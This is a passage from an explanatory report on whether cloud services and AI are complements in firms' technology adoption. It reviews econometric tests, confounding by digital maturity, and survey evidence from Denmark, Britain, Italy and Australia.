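Controls can also remove too much. If moving records to the cloud leads the furniture maker's staff to learn to combine and check them, the cloud has made the firm more mature. Part of the cloud's real effect on AI adoption then comes through maturity, and a regression that controls for maturity leaves that part out.

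### When both explanations are true

The two explanations can both be true. Suppose that in the same 1,000 firms, using the cloud raises the probability of using AI by five points. Mature cloud users now have an AI rate of 35%, and other cloud users have a rate of 10%. Overall, 30% of cloud users have AI, compared with 10% of other firms. This 20-point gap is the sum of the true five-point effect and the same 15-point bias. Controlling for the score that is right 80% of the time reduces the gap to 16 points, still more than three times the true effect.

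The cloud may therefore help firms adopt AI even if a common cause, such as digital maturity, explains part of the gap in adoption between cloud users and other firms. Some firms may also have bought cloud services to run their AI, which would widen the gap regardless of maturity.

### Testing whether firms adopt both

Nearly all the regressions described so far test for joint adoption, that is, whether firms with one technology are more likely to have the other. The logic comes from the profit table. A firm adopts AI if it expects to gain from it, and the expected gain varies between firms. If having the cloud adds €15,000 to that gain, cloud users will be more likely than other firms to find AI worthwhile.

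Iaria and Wang call this the correlation criterion. They describe it as a practical alternative to estimating how demand responds to prices, which requires models that are hard to estimate.

The test assumes that firms choose fairly well and that the controls capture everything that makes both technologies attractive. *Testing for complementarities in reduced-form regressions* (Arora, 1996) is a standard reference for both the test and its weakness, which is that any influence missing from the controls can produce the same correlation. Gentzkow shows that we can conclude little from the raw figures. A survey of two products gives three independent numbers: the shares of people who use only the first, only the second, or both. If many people use both, the products could be strong complements, or they could be close substitutes that appeal to the same people.

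Looking for joint adoption can also miss real complements. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that a firm that needs two highly complementary inputs, and pays a fixed cost each time it upgrades either one, may upgrade them at different dates. If the furniture maker bought a good server last year, for instance, it might start using AI now and move to the cloud only when the server wears out. A survey taken before that move would show the firm using AI but not the cloud.

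### Testing whether the combination pays

To test joint returns, researchers compare the profits or productivity of firms with both technologies, only one, or neither, and estimate P(1,1) − P(1,0) − P(0,1) + P(0,0) directly. This seems closer to the definition, but it works only if enough firms have chosen badly. If every firm picks its most profitable combination, a firm that uses AI without the cloud does so because its circumstances make that the best choice. Its profits are then a poor guide to what the furniture maker would earn by doing the same.

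The joint adoption test therefore works best when firms choose well, whereas the joint returns test works best when they choose almost at random. Brynjolfsson and Milgrom (2012) recognised in *Complementarity in Organizations* that real firms do neither.

Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, used simulations to measure how much this matters. In each sample of 300 simulated firms, every firm tried several random combinations of two practices and kept the most profitable one. Firms that tried more combinations were likely to make a better final choice. The table shows how often each test detected a real complementarity between two yes/no practices.

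| Combinations each firm tried | Joint adoption (% of samples) | Joint returns (% of samples) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 54 |
| 4 | 71 | 43 |
| 8 | 95 | 23 |
| 16 | 99 | 10 |

Researchers often recommend testing for joint returns when a technology is new, because firms are still experimenting with it. In simulations by Masschelein and Moers, this test did better than testing for joint adoption only when firms had tried just two combinations. They conclude that joint adoption is usually the better test for survey data.

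In one simulation, Masschelein and Moers added a hidden influence on both practices and removed the complementarity. The joint-adoption test still produced false positives in up to 12% of samples and the joint-returns test in up to 21%, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They based the strength of the hidden influence on studies of accounting practices. In research on AI, if digital maturity matters as much as in the 1,000-firm example, a joint-adoption test with the imperfect score would produce a false positive in almost every sample.

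The joint adoption test also did badly when both practices were worthwhile for most firms. In the worst case, 64% of firms would have gained most from using both fully even though neither helped the other, and the test reported a false link in as many as 37% of samples. This could become a problem in countries like Finland, where most firms already use the cloud and most use AI.

A common cause can just as easily bias a test of joint returns. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, AI could earn each mature firm €50,000 a year and other firms nothing, whether or not they use the cloud, with neither maturity nor the cloud otherwise affecting profit. Among AI users with the cloud, 96% are mature, so the average gain from AI across this group is €48,000. Among AI users without the cloud, 60% are mature, and the average gain is €30,000. The cloud therefore appears to add €18,000 to the value of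 AI, although it has no effect.

Controlling for maturity in the usual way would not solve this, because the regression would still assume that AI is worth the same to mature firms as to others. It would need a separate term for the extra gain that mature firms get from AI. Masschelein and Moers point out that most studies of accounting practices leave such terms out.

One partial solution is to follow the same firms over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between them. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* used this approach to study computer use and workplace reorganisation, which economists had long regarded as complements. After correcting for unobserved differences between workplaces, the study found no sizeable complementarity. But it may have captured only short-run effects, and a reorganisation can take years to produce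 benefits.

Even when both tests point to complementarity, both may be wrong. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that several different procedures can all err in the same direction. The direction depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved gains from each are related. If maturity increases the gains from both the cloud and AI, it may explain both the evidence that cloud users adopt AI more often and the evidence that they earn more from it.

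### Finding a change that affects only one technology

Athey and Stern's solution is to estimate the choice of practices and their effect on productivity together, using an outside influence that is unrelated to firms' unobserved gains. Suppose a price war makes the cloud cheaper in one region but not in another, and the firms in the two regions are otherwise alike. If the cloud leads firms to AI, AI use should rise in the first region. If maturity explains the whole link, AI use should stay the same, because the price war has not made anyone more mature. The estimated effect is

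effect of the cloud = difference in AI rate ÷ difference in cloud rate

Gentzkow's study of newspapers shows how a common cause can make two products look like complements. In a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area between 2000 and 2003, people who read the *Washington Post* online were also more likely to read it in print. Adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics removed about two thirds of the correlation, but the rest was still highly significant, so a joint-adoption test would have classified the two editions as complements.

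Gentzkow then used factors that make reading online easier but should not directly affect reading in print, such as internet access at work. If the editions were complements, people who read online because of this access should also have read more in print, but they read less. The full model implies that closing the online edition would have raised the number of print readers by about 27,000 a day, or 1.5%. The editions were substitutes, and people with a strong interest in news tended to read both.

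The method assumes that the outside influence does not affect the outcome in any other way. That assumption would fail if, for example, people who love reading were more likely to get office jobs with internet access. Gentzkow added detailed controls for occupation and industry, and the estimated effect became slightly stronger, which suggests that such differences between workers do not explain the result.

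This assumption is harder to meet for the cloud and AI. Fast broadband makes both the cloud and online chatbots easier to use, so it could raise AI use without any help from the cloud. A price war between cloud suppliers would have the same problem if they also cut the price of their AI tools. Hong, Kueng and Yang, in *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, found a more promising influence for a different pair of practices. They used differences across Canadian regions in how steeply income tax rises with pay. Where it rises steeply, workers keep less of a bonus, so performance pay is less attractive to firms. The tax should have little direct effect on whether managers let their staff make decisions, so any difference in that practice would point to complementarity.

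Even a suitable influence may change AI use too little to measure. Suppose the price war raises cloud use from 50% to 60% of firms, and using the cloud raises a firm's probability of using AI by five percentage points. AI use would then rise by half a point, from 20% to 20.5%. Researchers would need about 50,000 firms in each region for that difference to equal two standard errors.

Repeated observations can also help separate the two explanations. Gentzkow points out that someone who finds two newspapers complementary will tend to read both on some days and neither on others. A keen reader who regards them as substitutes will also read both often, but will be more likely to alternate. Firms seldom start and stop using cloud services or AI, so an adoption survey provides much less of this information than a record of newspaper reading.

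A single model can also include both explanations. Perry, Moschini and Hennessy (2016) built one for farmers' choices of herbicide-tolerant soybeans and conservation tillage, which disturbs the soil less than ordinary ploughing. They estimated how much each choice raises the value of the other, while allowing for unobserved differences that make some farmers more likely to choose both.

### What each explanation implies for a cloud subsidy

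In the profit table, the furniture maker earns €500,000 with neither technology and €498,000 with both. A subsidy of €3,000 a year for cloud services would raise its profit with both to €501,000, making adopting both the best choice. The firm would then adopt AI even though the government had subsidised only the cloud services.

If cloud services and AI were not complements, AI would reduce the furniture maker's profit by €12,000 with or without the cloud. Its profit with both would then be €483,000. A subsidy of more than €5,000 would lead it to use the cloud, but no cloud subsidy would lead it to use AI. A subsidy might even delay AI adoption if moving records to the cloud kept the firm's two IT specialists busy for a year.

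The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 firms, among which a survey shows that cloud users are 15 percentage points more likely to use AI. Suppose a subsidy of €2,000 a year per firm persuades 100 more firms to use the cloud. The 500 firms that already use it will claim the money too, so the subsidy will cost €1.2 million a year.

| True effect of the cloud on AI use | Extra AI users | Yearly cost per extra AI user |
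|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 15 | €80,000 |
| 5 points | 5 | €240,000 |
| None | 0 | No extra users |

Limiting the subsidy to new cloud customers would cut its cost to €200,000 a year, or about €13,000 per extra AI user if cloud use caused the whole gap. If maturity explained the gap instead, the subsidy would add no AI users.

If maturity is the cause, the government would have to raise maturity itself. In the example, making 100 more firms mature would add 25 AI users and 60 cloud users. Such a policy is harder to design because "maturity" could mean anything from orderly records to an owner who enjoys new technology. Advice or management training might improve the records but would probably do little to change the owner's tastes.

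Complementarity alone does not justify subsidising the cloud either. A government that mainly wants more firms to use AI could pay for AI directly. The furniture maker would adopt both technologies if it received the €3,000 for using AI instead of the cloud. In the 1,000-firm example, only 175 existing AI users could claim an AI subsidy, while 500 existing cloud users could claim a cloud subsidy. The cloud subsidy is easier to justify if officials cannot check whether a firm uses AI, or if wider cloud use has other benefits.

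## Whether one underlying factor explains the pattern

Before trying to make firms more digitally mature, a government would want to know whether digital maturity is a single trait. Researchers can't observe maturity directly, but they can test its implications. If a single trait drives the adoption of every digital technology, then cloud services, data analysis and IT staff are all rough measures of it, and each should predict the adoption of every advanced technology, robots as well as AI. Each should also lose most of its predictive power when researchers compare firms that score the same on a good measure of maturity.

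If cloud services complement AI, cloud use should predict AI adoption better than it predicts robot adoption, because cloud storage helps a firm train a model on its records but does little for a welding robot.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis estimates how many hidden traits it takes to explain a set of correlations. In the simplest version, a firm's use of technology i depends on one trait, m:

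use of i = λᵢ × m + uᵢ

The loading, λᵢ, measures how strongly the technology is related to the trait, and uᵢ covers everything particular to that technology. If every variable has a variance of one and the u terms are unrelated, the correlation between two technologies is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for cloud services and 0.4 for AI, the correlation would be 0.32. The researcher uses a computer to find the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations in the data, and adds a second trait if one cannot reproduce them.

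This gives a simple check. If two technologies are equally correlated with a third, they must have the same loading, so they should also be equally correlated with any other technology. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, report how many of about 7,500 British firms used each of five technologies in 2023, and how often firms used them together. Their figures imply these correlations:

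| | Specialised software | AI | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Specialised equipment | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Cloud services and specialised equipment are almost equally correlated with specialised software. If one underlying factor explained the pattern, they would also be about equally correlated with AI, but the correlation with AI is four times as large for cloud services as for equipment. The correlation with robots is three times as large for equipment as for cloud services. With this many firms, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.01, so chance cannot explain the differences.

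It therefore takes at least two factors to explain the pattern, perhaps one for handling information and one for machinery. But the second may be a firm's industry, since manufacturers need robots and equipment while consultancies need neither. Among firms in the same industry, a single factor could still explain most of the pattern.

### Scores that count technologies

Official statistics usually measure digital maturity with a simple count. The best-known one, the Digital Intensity Index, counts how many of 12 technologies a firm uses, and a firm with at least four has "basic" digital intensity. Eurostat (2024) derives the index from the same survey that provides the EU's AI adoption rates. In 2023, 59% of EU firms reached the basic level, including 91% of large firms, according to EU Reporter's *How digitalized have the EU’s enterprises become?* The EU wants more than 90% of small and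 medium-sized firms to reach it by 2030, according to Eurostat.

AI was one of the 12 technologies in Eurostat's 2023 index, so a researcher who used that index to predict AI use would partly be predicting AI with itself. A firm with three of the other technologies could reach the basic level just by starting to use AI. Even if all 12 technologies were equally common and unrelated to one another, this overlap would give each a correlation of 1 ÷ √12, or 0.29, with the total score. The OECD study avoided the problem by leaving AI out of its measure of technology intensity. Eurostat has used several versions of the index, so researchers need to check which technologies it included each year.

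Some of the items are also weak measures of maturity. According to CBS's *Level of digitalisation in companies*, the 2025 list includes whether more than half of the employees have internet access for work and whether the firm's connection reaches 30 megabits per second. Almost any accountancy firm would get the point for internet access, while a cleaning company with excellent IT might not, because most of its staff don't work at a computer.

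Arroyabe, Arranz and colleagues, in *Analyzing AI adoption in European SMEs*, analysed a survey from early 2020 of 12,108 EU firms with no more than 250 employees. They measured "digital capabilities" by counting how many of six technologies other than AI each firm used: cloud services, big data analysis, robots, smart devices, fast infrastructure and blockchain. About 16% of firms with three of these technologies counted as AI adopters, compared with 52% of those with five or six.

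To justify adding the technologies together, Arroyabe and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.718. This statistic measures how consistently a set of items varies together. For k items with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An alpha of 0.718 for six items implies an average correlation of about 0.3, but it doesn't show that the six technologies reflect a single trait. Two unrelated traits could produce nearly the same alpha. If the technologies formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group and zero between them, the average correlation would still be 0.3 and alpha would be 0.72. Like technology intensity, the count gives every technology equal weight.

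Arroyabe and colleagues also ran a factor analysis to check whether the survey's format had distorted the answers. They found five factors, the largest of which explained only 22% of the variation. Several factors would be expected even if there were a single digital trait, because the analysis apparently included questions about innovation and the local business environment as well as technology.

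Firms also answered questions about innovation, such as whether they had introduced a new product or a new way of selling. If the technology count only reflected general inventiveness, its link with AI should shrink a lot once the model includes innovation. In a model that also included the business environment, the coefficient on the count fell only from 0.86 to 0.80, while the coefficient on innovation fell from 0.45 to 0.19. Inventiveness therefore seems to explain little of the link between AI and other digital technologies, although a few yes/no questions measure it only roughly.

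### Three groups of technology in Denmark

*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) allows a better test because it compares the predictors of several kinds of technology while holding industry fixed. Statistics Denmark surveyed private firms with at least five employees and received 2,326 responses in summer 2023 and 1,907 in autumn 2024. The researchers linked the responses to official register data on firms and workers for 2022. Only 23% of the firms contacted responded in the first wave and 19% in the second. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of firm that seldom responded, but this cannot correct for any tendency of firms interested in AI to respond more often.

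The study divides technologies into three groups. Core AI consists of machine learning, natural language processing, machine vision and voice recognition, and 31% of firms used at least one. Only the 2024 survey covered generative AI, which about half of firms used. The third group includes robots, automated storage, touchscreens and augmented reality, along with software that makes decisions automatically, which may contain AI.

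Pulito and colleagues measured digitalisation by asking firms how much of their information was digital in six areas, such as finance, marketing and production. Each area scores from 0 for none to 3 for all, so the total runs from 0 to 18. The average was about 12, with a standard deviation of about five. If the furniture maker moved all its production records and most of its supply records from paper to computer, its score would rise by about five points. Firms also rated how important cloud services were to their IT, and 76% considered them pretty or very important.

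The table gives the estimated difference in the probability of using each group of technologies, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The model adjusts for firm size, age, industry, region, trade and the make-up of the workforce. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| | Core AI | Generative AI | Robots and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitalisation index higher by one standard deviation | 8.1 (1.2) | 8.7 (1.6) | 5.8 (1.3) |
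| Considers cloud services important | 6.9 (3.2) | 12.1 (4.0) | 4.0 (3.3) |
| Ten points more STEM graduates in the workforce | 1.6 (0.7) | 1.6 (1.1) | 0.8 (0.9) |
| Ten points more other graduates in the workforce | 1.8 (0.8) | 3.1 (1.1) | 0.0 (0.9) |

The digitalisation index clearly predicts use of all three groups, which is consistent with a single maturity factor. For core AI, the difference in use is 8 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model's other variables, which is large given that 31% of firms use it. Larger firms were also more likely to use each group.

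Cloud services are clearly linked to core and generative AI but not to robots and similar technologies. Pulito and colleagues conclude that AI depends more on digital infrastructure than the other technologies do. We would expect this if cloud services complemented AI, but the evidence is weak. The estimates for core AI and robots, 6.9 and 4.0 points, differ by less than either standard error, so the true links could easily be equal.

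If a single factor, maturity, explains the pattern, the cloud coefficient can still differ between technologies, but its ratio to the index coefficient should be roughly the same for each. This is because a model would use the index and the cloud answer only to estimate a firm's maturity, and that estimate doesn't depend on which technology the model predicts. For core AI, the ratio is 0.85. For robots and similar technologies, the index coefficient is 5.8 points, so a single factor would imply a cloud coefficient of about 0.85 × 5.8 = 4.9 points. The actual estimate of 4.0 is close to this, so the Danish cloud results are compatible with a single factor.

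### Graduates, industries and the number of technologies

The results for graduates are harder to explain with a single factor. Firms with more graduates from outside STEM were more likely to use generative AI but no more likely to use robots, and the difference between the two estimates is about twice its standard error. This fits the idea that graduates do more of the work AI can help with. A firm's use of a technology therefore seems to depend partly on the work its staff do and partly on how digital the firm is.

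Pulito and colleagues go further and associate STEM graduates with core AI and other graduates with generative AI. The link between STEM graduates and core AI is the less certain of the two. Both types of graduate predict core AI about equally well in the table, and the estimate for STEM graduates is no longer significant once the model includes the shares of women and immigrants in the workforce. However, a separate procedure that selects variables by how well they predict adoption selected STEM graduates for core AI, so the link may be real but sensitive to the choice of model.

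The results by industry are also evidence against a trait that has the same effect on AI adoption in every industry. A one-standard-deviation increase in the digitalisation index was associated with 11 points more core AI adoption in manufacturing and 10 points more in knowledge-intensive services, but only 2.6 points more in trade and transport, an estimate that was not statistically significant. The data explanation does not obviously account for this gap either, since shops and hauliers also have plenty of records that AI could analyse.

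Among firms that had adopted core AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with about 0.3 more technologies, out of all those surveyed. Considering the cloud important was associated with 0.17 more, but this estimate is not clearly different from zero, with a rough 95% interval from −0.4 to 0.7. Pulito and colleagues suggest that the cloud helps firms start using AI but may not help them go further. However, the interval is wide enough that the cloud could matter as much as the index does.

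Looking only at firms that adopted AI can also hide a real link. Those that adopted it without relying on the cloud probably had some other advantage, such as an enthusiastic owner or very good engineers. That advantage would lead them to adopt other technologies too, so they would look more like the adopters that relied on the cloud.

The digital variables probably don't just reflect how productive a firm was a decade earlier. If they did, past productivity should predict AI use and weaken the other links. Pulito and colleagues ranked firms by their productivity between 2008 and 2015 and added the rankings to the model. The coefficients on the index and the cloud did not fall, and the share of variation explained, using a version of R-squared for logit models, rose only from 17.1% to 17.4%. These two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the sample shrank from 2,857 firms to 1,773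 and lost the younger ones.

The biggest weakness of the Danish study is timing. The workforce data come from 2022, before the surveys, but firms answered questions about digital records, the cloud and AI on the same form. A firm may have digitised its records for an AI project, or may consider the cloud important because its cloud package includes AI. A respondent who is proud of the firm's technology might also give high answers throughout.

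### Management in 2020 and AI in 2023

Coyle and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing one possible common cause, management quality, which they measured three years before AI use. In 2020, Britain's statistical office asked firms with at least ten employees how they dealt with problems, tracked performance, set targets, and promoted and trained staff. Coyle and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged about 0.6. In its 2023 survey, the office asked the same firms about AI, cloud services, robots, specialised software and specialised equipment.

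Firms with better management in 2020 were more likely to use AI in 2023. Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity, a management score 0.1 higher was associated with a 2.6 percentage point higher probability of using AI. About a third of the firms in this comparison used AI. The survey did not cover technology in 2020, so some firms may already have been using AI then, but few can have had chatbots like ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022.

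Coyle and colleagues found a weaker link between management and cloud services, and no clear link with the other three technologies. They argue that this pattern is unlikely to reflect a general difference between good and bad firms, because better firms should then use more of every technology. But their main results leave out firms that described a technology as "not applicable" to their business. Half of all firms gave this answer for AI and 65% for robots. When they count these firms as non-users in the appendix, the pattern changes. The table shows the percentage-point difference in use associated with a 0.1 higher management score, with standard errors in brackets.

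| Technology | Leaving out "not applicable" | Counting "not applicable" as non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.6 (0.9) | 2.1 (0.5) |
| Cloud services | 1.2 (0.3) | 3.0 (0.3) |
| Specialised software | 0.1 (0.2) | 3.0 (0.3) |
| Specialised equipment | 0.2 (0.4) | 1.6 (0.7) |
| Robots | −0.2 (0.6) | 0.7 (0.3) |

When the "not applicable" firms are included, management predicts all five technologies, although its link with robots is significant only at a looser threshold than usual. The coefficients for cloud services and specialised software are now both larger than the one for AI. These results look much more like what a general factor would produce.

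Neither way of counting is clearly right. A law firm has no use for a welding robot however good its managers are, so it makes little sense to count it as having failed to adopt one. But AI can help with so many tasks that "not applicable" may often mean that nobody at the firm has looked for a use. Finding uses for technology is part of a manager's job, so leaving these firms out could remove some of the effect the study was meant to measure.

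Leaving them out also creates a ceiling. Among firms that used cloud services or considered them applicable but had not tried them, about 93% were users, so better management could raise the share only a little. Comparing odds is one way around this. A management score 0.1 higher raises the odds of using AI by about 12% and the odds of using cloud services by about 20%, so on this scale management is more strongly linked to cloud use than to AI use. The ceiling does not explain the result for specialised software, however. About 93% of the relevant firms used it too, but the odds of using it rise by only about 1%.

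The difference between AI and robots is the most reliable sign that management matters more for some technologies than for others. Management is more strongly linked to AI than to robots whichever way one counts the "not applicable" firms, and in both cases the gap between the two estimates is more than twice its standard error. A ceiling effect can't explain this gap, because only about 11% of firms use AI and 10% use robots when all the "not applicable" firms count as non-users.

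Coyle and colleagues also checked whether management only reflected a general interest in technology, by adding a variable for using any of the other four technologies. The estimate for AI hardly changed, falling from 2.6 points to 2.5. But about 94% of the firms in that model used at least one of the four, so the variable mainly separates a few dozen firms from the rest. Such a rough control, like the imperfect maturity score in the earlier example, could leave most of a common cause's effect in the estimate.

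### Which management practices matter

Tracking performance and setting targets had the clearest links with AI use. Each 0.1 increase in the score for tracking performance was associated with 2.2 points more AI use, and the figure for setting targets was 1.7. The links with solving problems systematically and with employment practices were weaker and not statistically significant.

A firm that tracks many performance figures probably also has more data, so Coyle and colleagues controlled for the number of types of data analysis each firm used, from zero to five. They report that their findings still held. This is true for targets, but the estimate for tracking performance fell to 1.4 points and was no longer significant. Part of the link between tracking and AI adoption may therefore come from the data that tracking produces.

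Data analysis remained a strong predictor of AI use among firms with equal scores for tracking performance. Each extra type of analysis was associated with about five points more AI use. If good management were the only reason that firms both analysed data and used AI, this link should have mostly disappeared. But firms reported both their data analysis and their AI use for 2023, and one of the five types of analysis was "algorithmic models", which could include machine learning.

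Who makes decisions within a firm may also matter. Among firms with several sites, those whose headquarters decided on new products were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let individual sites decide. Coyle and colleagues suggest that staff close to the work are better at finding uses for AI. Firms that left these decisions to headquarters were also 7.9 points less likely to use robots, a similar but less precise estimate, so the link does not seem to be specific to AI.

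### How much management could explain

Management could be a common cause of cloud use and AI use even if it predicts AI use better than robot use. It may have been a common cause among the Italian firms in the central bank's study.

We can use the British figures to estimate roughly how much of the link between cloud use and AI adoption is explained by management. About 10.7% of cloud users had adopted AI, compared with 2.3% of other firms, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. To estimate the bias, we can use the earlier formula with management in place of maturity.

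If "not applicable" firms are counted as non-users, the effect of management on AI is 0.206 for a full point on the management score. The covariance between management and cloud use is about 0.008, which is the link between them (0.299) times the variance of the management score (about 0.027). The variance of cloud use is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The bias is therefore about 0.206 × 0.008 ÷ 0.19 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points.

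Management as measured in 2020 would then explain only about a tenth of the gap. The true share could be larger, because 16 questions cannot fully capture how a firm is run. If half of the variation in the score were random error, management's contribution would double to roughly two points, still leaving most of the gap unexplained.

Firm size and industry probably account for some of the rest of the gap, since the simple comparison of cloud users with other firms adjusts for neither. A common cause narrower than general digital maturity could also contribute. For example, an owner interested in data but not in machinery would buy cloud services and AI but not robots. Evidence that cloud use is more closely associated with AI than with robots counts against one trait behind every technology, but it can't show whether the cloud helps firms use AI or whether owners like this one simply buy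 both.

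## What timing and tax policy show about cause and effect

If a study measures firms' technology several years before they adopt AI, the firms can't have bought that technology because they were already using AI. But a lasting trait such as good management could still explain both the technology and the later adoption. Coyle and colleagues linked good management to British firms' AI use three years later.

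A firm may also invest early because it expects to use AI. The furniture maker's model for predicting breakdowns needs a history of machine readings, so if the firm wants the model by 2020, it might install sensors in 2017. A survey would then record digital investment before AI adoption, even though the plan to use AI caused the investment.

### Earlier digital investment in Italy

*Technological path-dependency in AI adoption* (Brunetti, Dughera and Ricci, 2025) uses a survey that INAPP, an Italian public research institute, ran in 2018 and 2022. About 7,000 firms with at least nine employees answered both times. The 2018 survey recorded whether they had adopted robots or any of three "information technologies" (big data analysis, the Internet of Things and augmented reality) between 2015 and 2017. The 2022 survey recorded whether they had invested in AI between 2019 and 2021. The earlier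 technologies did not include cloud services, so the study concerns data and machinery.

About 19% of the firms had adopted at least one of the earlier technologies, and only 1.3% later invested in AI. Italy's official AI rate at the time was higher, at about 6.4%, probably because the official survey counts firms that use AI even if they haven't invested in it.

Brunetti and colleagues first ran a probit that adjusted for firm size, sales, industry, region and workforce. It also adjusted for the top manager's age, sex and education, which few technology surveys record. They then used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each firm was to have had digital technology, given its other characteristics, and compares firms that had it with about equally likely firms that did not. The table gives the estimated difference in the probability of investing in AI, in percentage points,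 with standard errors in brackets.

| Characteristic of the firm | All firms | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| Any earlier digital technology | 1.5 (0.4) | 2.4 (0.9) |
| Information technologies | 1.8 (0.4) | 3.6 (0.8) |
| Robots | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.4 (1.2) |
| Used a tax incentive in 2017 | 0.9 (0.5) | 4.6 (1.2) |
| Offers extra employee benefits | 2.0 (0.6) | 2.9 (1.2) |

A difference of 1.5 percentage points is large when only 1.3% of firms invested in AI. The estimates are higher for matched firms, which Brunetti and colleagues read as a sign that the link is stronger when similar firms are compared. But the matched firms are also larger. Firms without digital technology typically had about 45 employees before matching and about 98 after. Larger firms invest in AI more often, so the same proportional increase amounts to more percentage points.

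Earlier investment in robots predicted AI investment as well as earlier investment in information technologies did. If earlier investments helped mainly by supplying data, big data analysis and connected sensors should have been better predictors than robots. Brunetti and colleagues estimated a separate model for each technology, so the similarity may partly reflect firms that had both. Still, one would expect this result if some firms simply buy new technology sooner than others. In services, information technologies were associated with 2.1 points more AI investment and robots with 1.1, but the estimate for robots is too imprecise to show a real difference.

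Employee benefits are another reason to suspect a lasting trait. Firms that offered benefits beyond what the law or their contracts required, such as help with childcare, were two percentage points more likely to invest in AI. Brunetti and colleagues suggest that such benefits make staff more willing to work with new technology. But they could equally be a sign that a firm is profitable or well run, and so had more money and ability to digitise in 2015. Matching can't remove this kind of difference unless the survey measured it.

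The survey also asked about training in AI. Brunetti and colleagues conclude that earlier information technologies encouraged firms to provide this training and that robots did not. Among matched firms, however, the estimates are 1.6 points for information technologies and 1.3 for robots. The estimate for robots is not statistically significant, mainly because fewer firms had robots.

### First mentions in Australian company reports

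A firm may start spending on a technology well before it reports using it in an annual survey. Nguyen and Hambur (2023) allowed for this in *Adoption of Emerging Digital General-purpose Technologies*, a study for the Reserve Bank of Australia. They searched listed companies' annual reports and investor calls for terms connected with cloud computing or AI, and treated the first year with at least two mentions as the year of adoption. Companies seemed to be investing already in the year before adoption, so Nguyen and Hambur used characteristics from two years before adoption as predictors.

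The comparison uses about 5,300 yearly observations from 2013 to 2022 of companies outside the IT industry that had not yet adopted either technology. Of the companies that had not adopted before 2022, about 7% did so that year. Within the same industry and year, larger companies were more likely to adopt. The probability was 2.7 percentage points higher for a company with assets of 414 million Australian dollars, typical of adopters in 2022, than for one with 43 million, typical of non-adopters. It was 1.8 points higher for companies with positive cash flow.

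These are measures of size and money, so the study can't show whether digital capital leads to AI adoption. It also counts cloud services and AI as one outcome, and most of what firms adopted was cloud services. It is still useful here for identifying possible common causes. For example, a company with spare cash can pay for cloud migration one year and an AI project the next, even if the migration doesn't make the AI project any easier.

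Nguyen and Hambur also found that, among companies of similar size, those with a director who had worked in the IT industry were 32 percentage points more likely to have adopted cloud services or AI by 2022. But the information on directors dates from March 2023, after the adoption it might explain. A company that moved to the cloud in 2016 could have recruited its IT expert in 2020 to run what it had bought. Nguyen and Hambur acknowledge that they cannot tell whether these directors led companies to adopt the technology or were recruited because of it.

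### Who claims a tax incentive

Unlike timing, policy changes can show whether digital investment causes firms to adopt AI, if they alter that investment for reasons unrelated to the firms themselves. A firm's own decision to claim an incentive does not meet this condition.

Brunetti and colleagues recorded whether each Italian firm had used at least one investment incentive in 2017, such as extra depreciation on new equipment or a tax credit for research. They conclude that the incentives supported AI adoption only among firms that were already digitalised, but they report the evidence inconsistently. They write in the introduction that the link between incentives and AI disappears in the matched sample, but their results table shows a link of 4.6 points in that sample, compared with 0.9 among all firms. The estimate was about two points when they matched firms on information technologies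 or robots instead.

Neither version tests the conclusion. The matched sample contains firms with and without earlier digital technology, so its estimate is an average over both. Testing the conclusion would require estimating the link between incentives and AI separately for each group and comparing the results. Brunetti and colleagues did this for employee benefits but report no comparison for incentives.

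If the comparison showed a link only among digitalised firms, complementarity would explain it, because an incentive that makes AI cheaper should persuade more firms to adopt it when it is already close to being worthwhile for them. Selection could also explain it. A digitalised firm that claims an incentive may be halfway through a plan to automate its factory, with AI as the next step, while a firm without digital technology may be claiming for an ordinary lathe. Only the first firm would then adopt AI after its claim, even if both would have bought the same things without the incentive.

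Even if officials had assigned the incentives at random, a stronger response from digitalised firms would not show that digital capital caused the difference. In the Italian sample, 47% of digitalised firms had a graduate as top manager, compared with 36% of other firms, and 60% exported, compared with 37%. Having a graduate manager or exporting could itself make a firm readier to use AI.

### A British tax break for owned equipment

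DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues (2024), in *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?*, studied a policy whose effect on a firm depended on its past investment. From April 2008, Britain's Annual Investment Allowance let firms deduct the cost of machinery and equipment, including computers and software, from taxable profits up to a yearly ceiling. Cloud services did not qualify. The ceiling began at £50,000, rose to £100,000, fell to £25,000, and reached £500,000 in 2014.

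If the furniture maker usually invests £40,000 a year, an allowance with a £50,000 ceiling makes another £5,000 server cheaper. A car-parts manufacturer that invests £2 million gets the same allowance but uses it up long before it considers another server. The allowance therefore encouraged extra investment only at firms below the ceiling.

DeStefano and colleagues sorted firms by their average investment in 2005 and 2006, before the government announced the policy, so firms could not change groups by adjusting their spending. A firm counted as affected if this average was below the ceiling for at least one later year. Firms whose average was above the ceiling for every later year served as the comparison.

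The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. If yearly investment rises by £30,000 at affected firms and £10,000 at the others, the estimated effect is £20,000. Subtracting removes any constant gap between the groups. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets for the technologies.

| Outcome | Period | Effect at affected firms |
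|---|---|---|
| Investment in computer hardware | 2007–2013 | +41% |
| Investment in software | 2007–2013 | +28% |
| Investment in land and buildings | 2007–2013 | no clear change |
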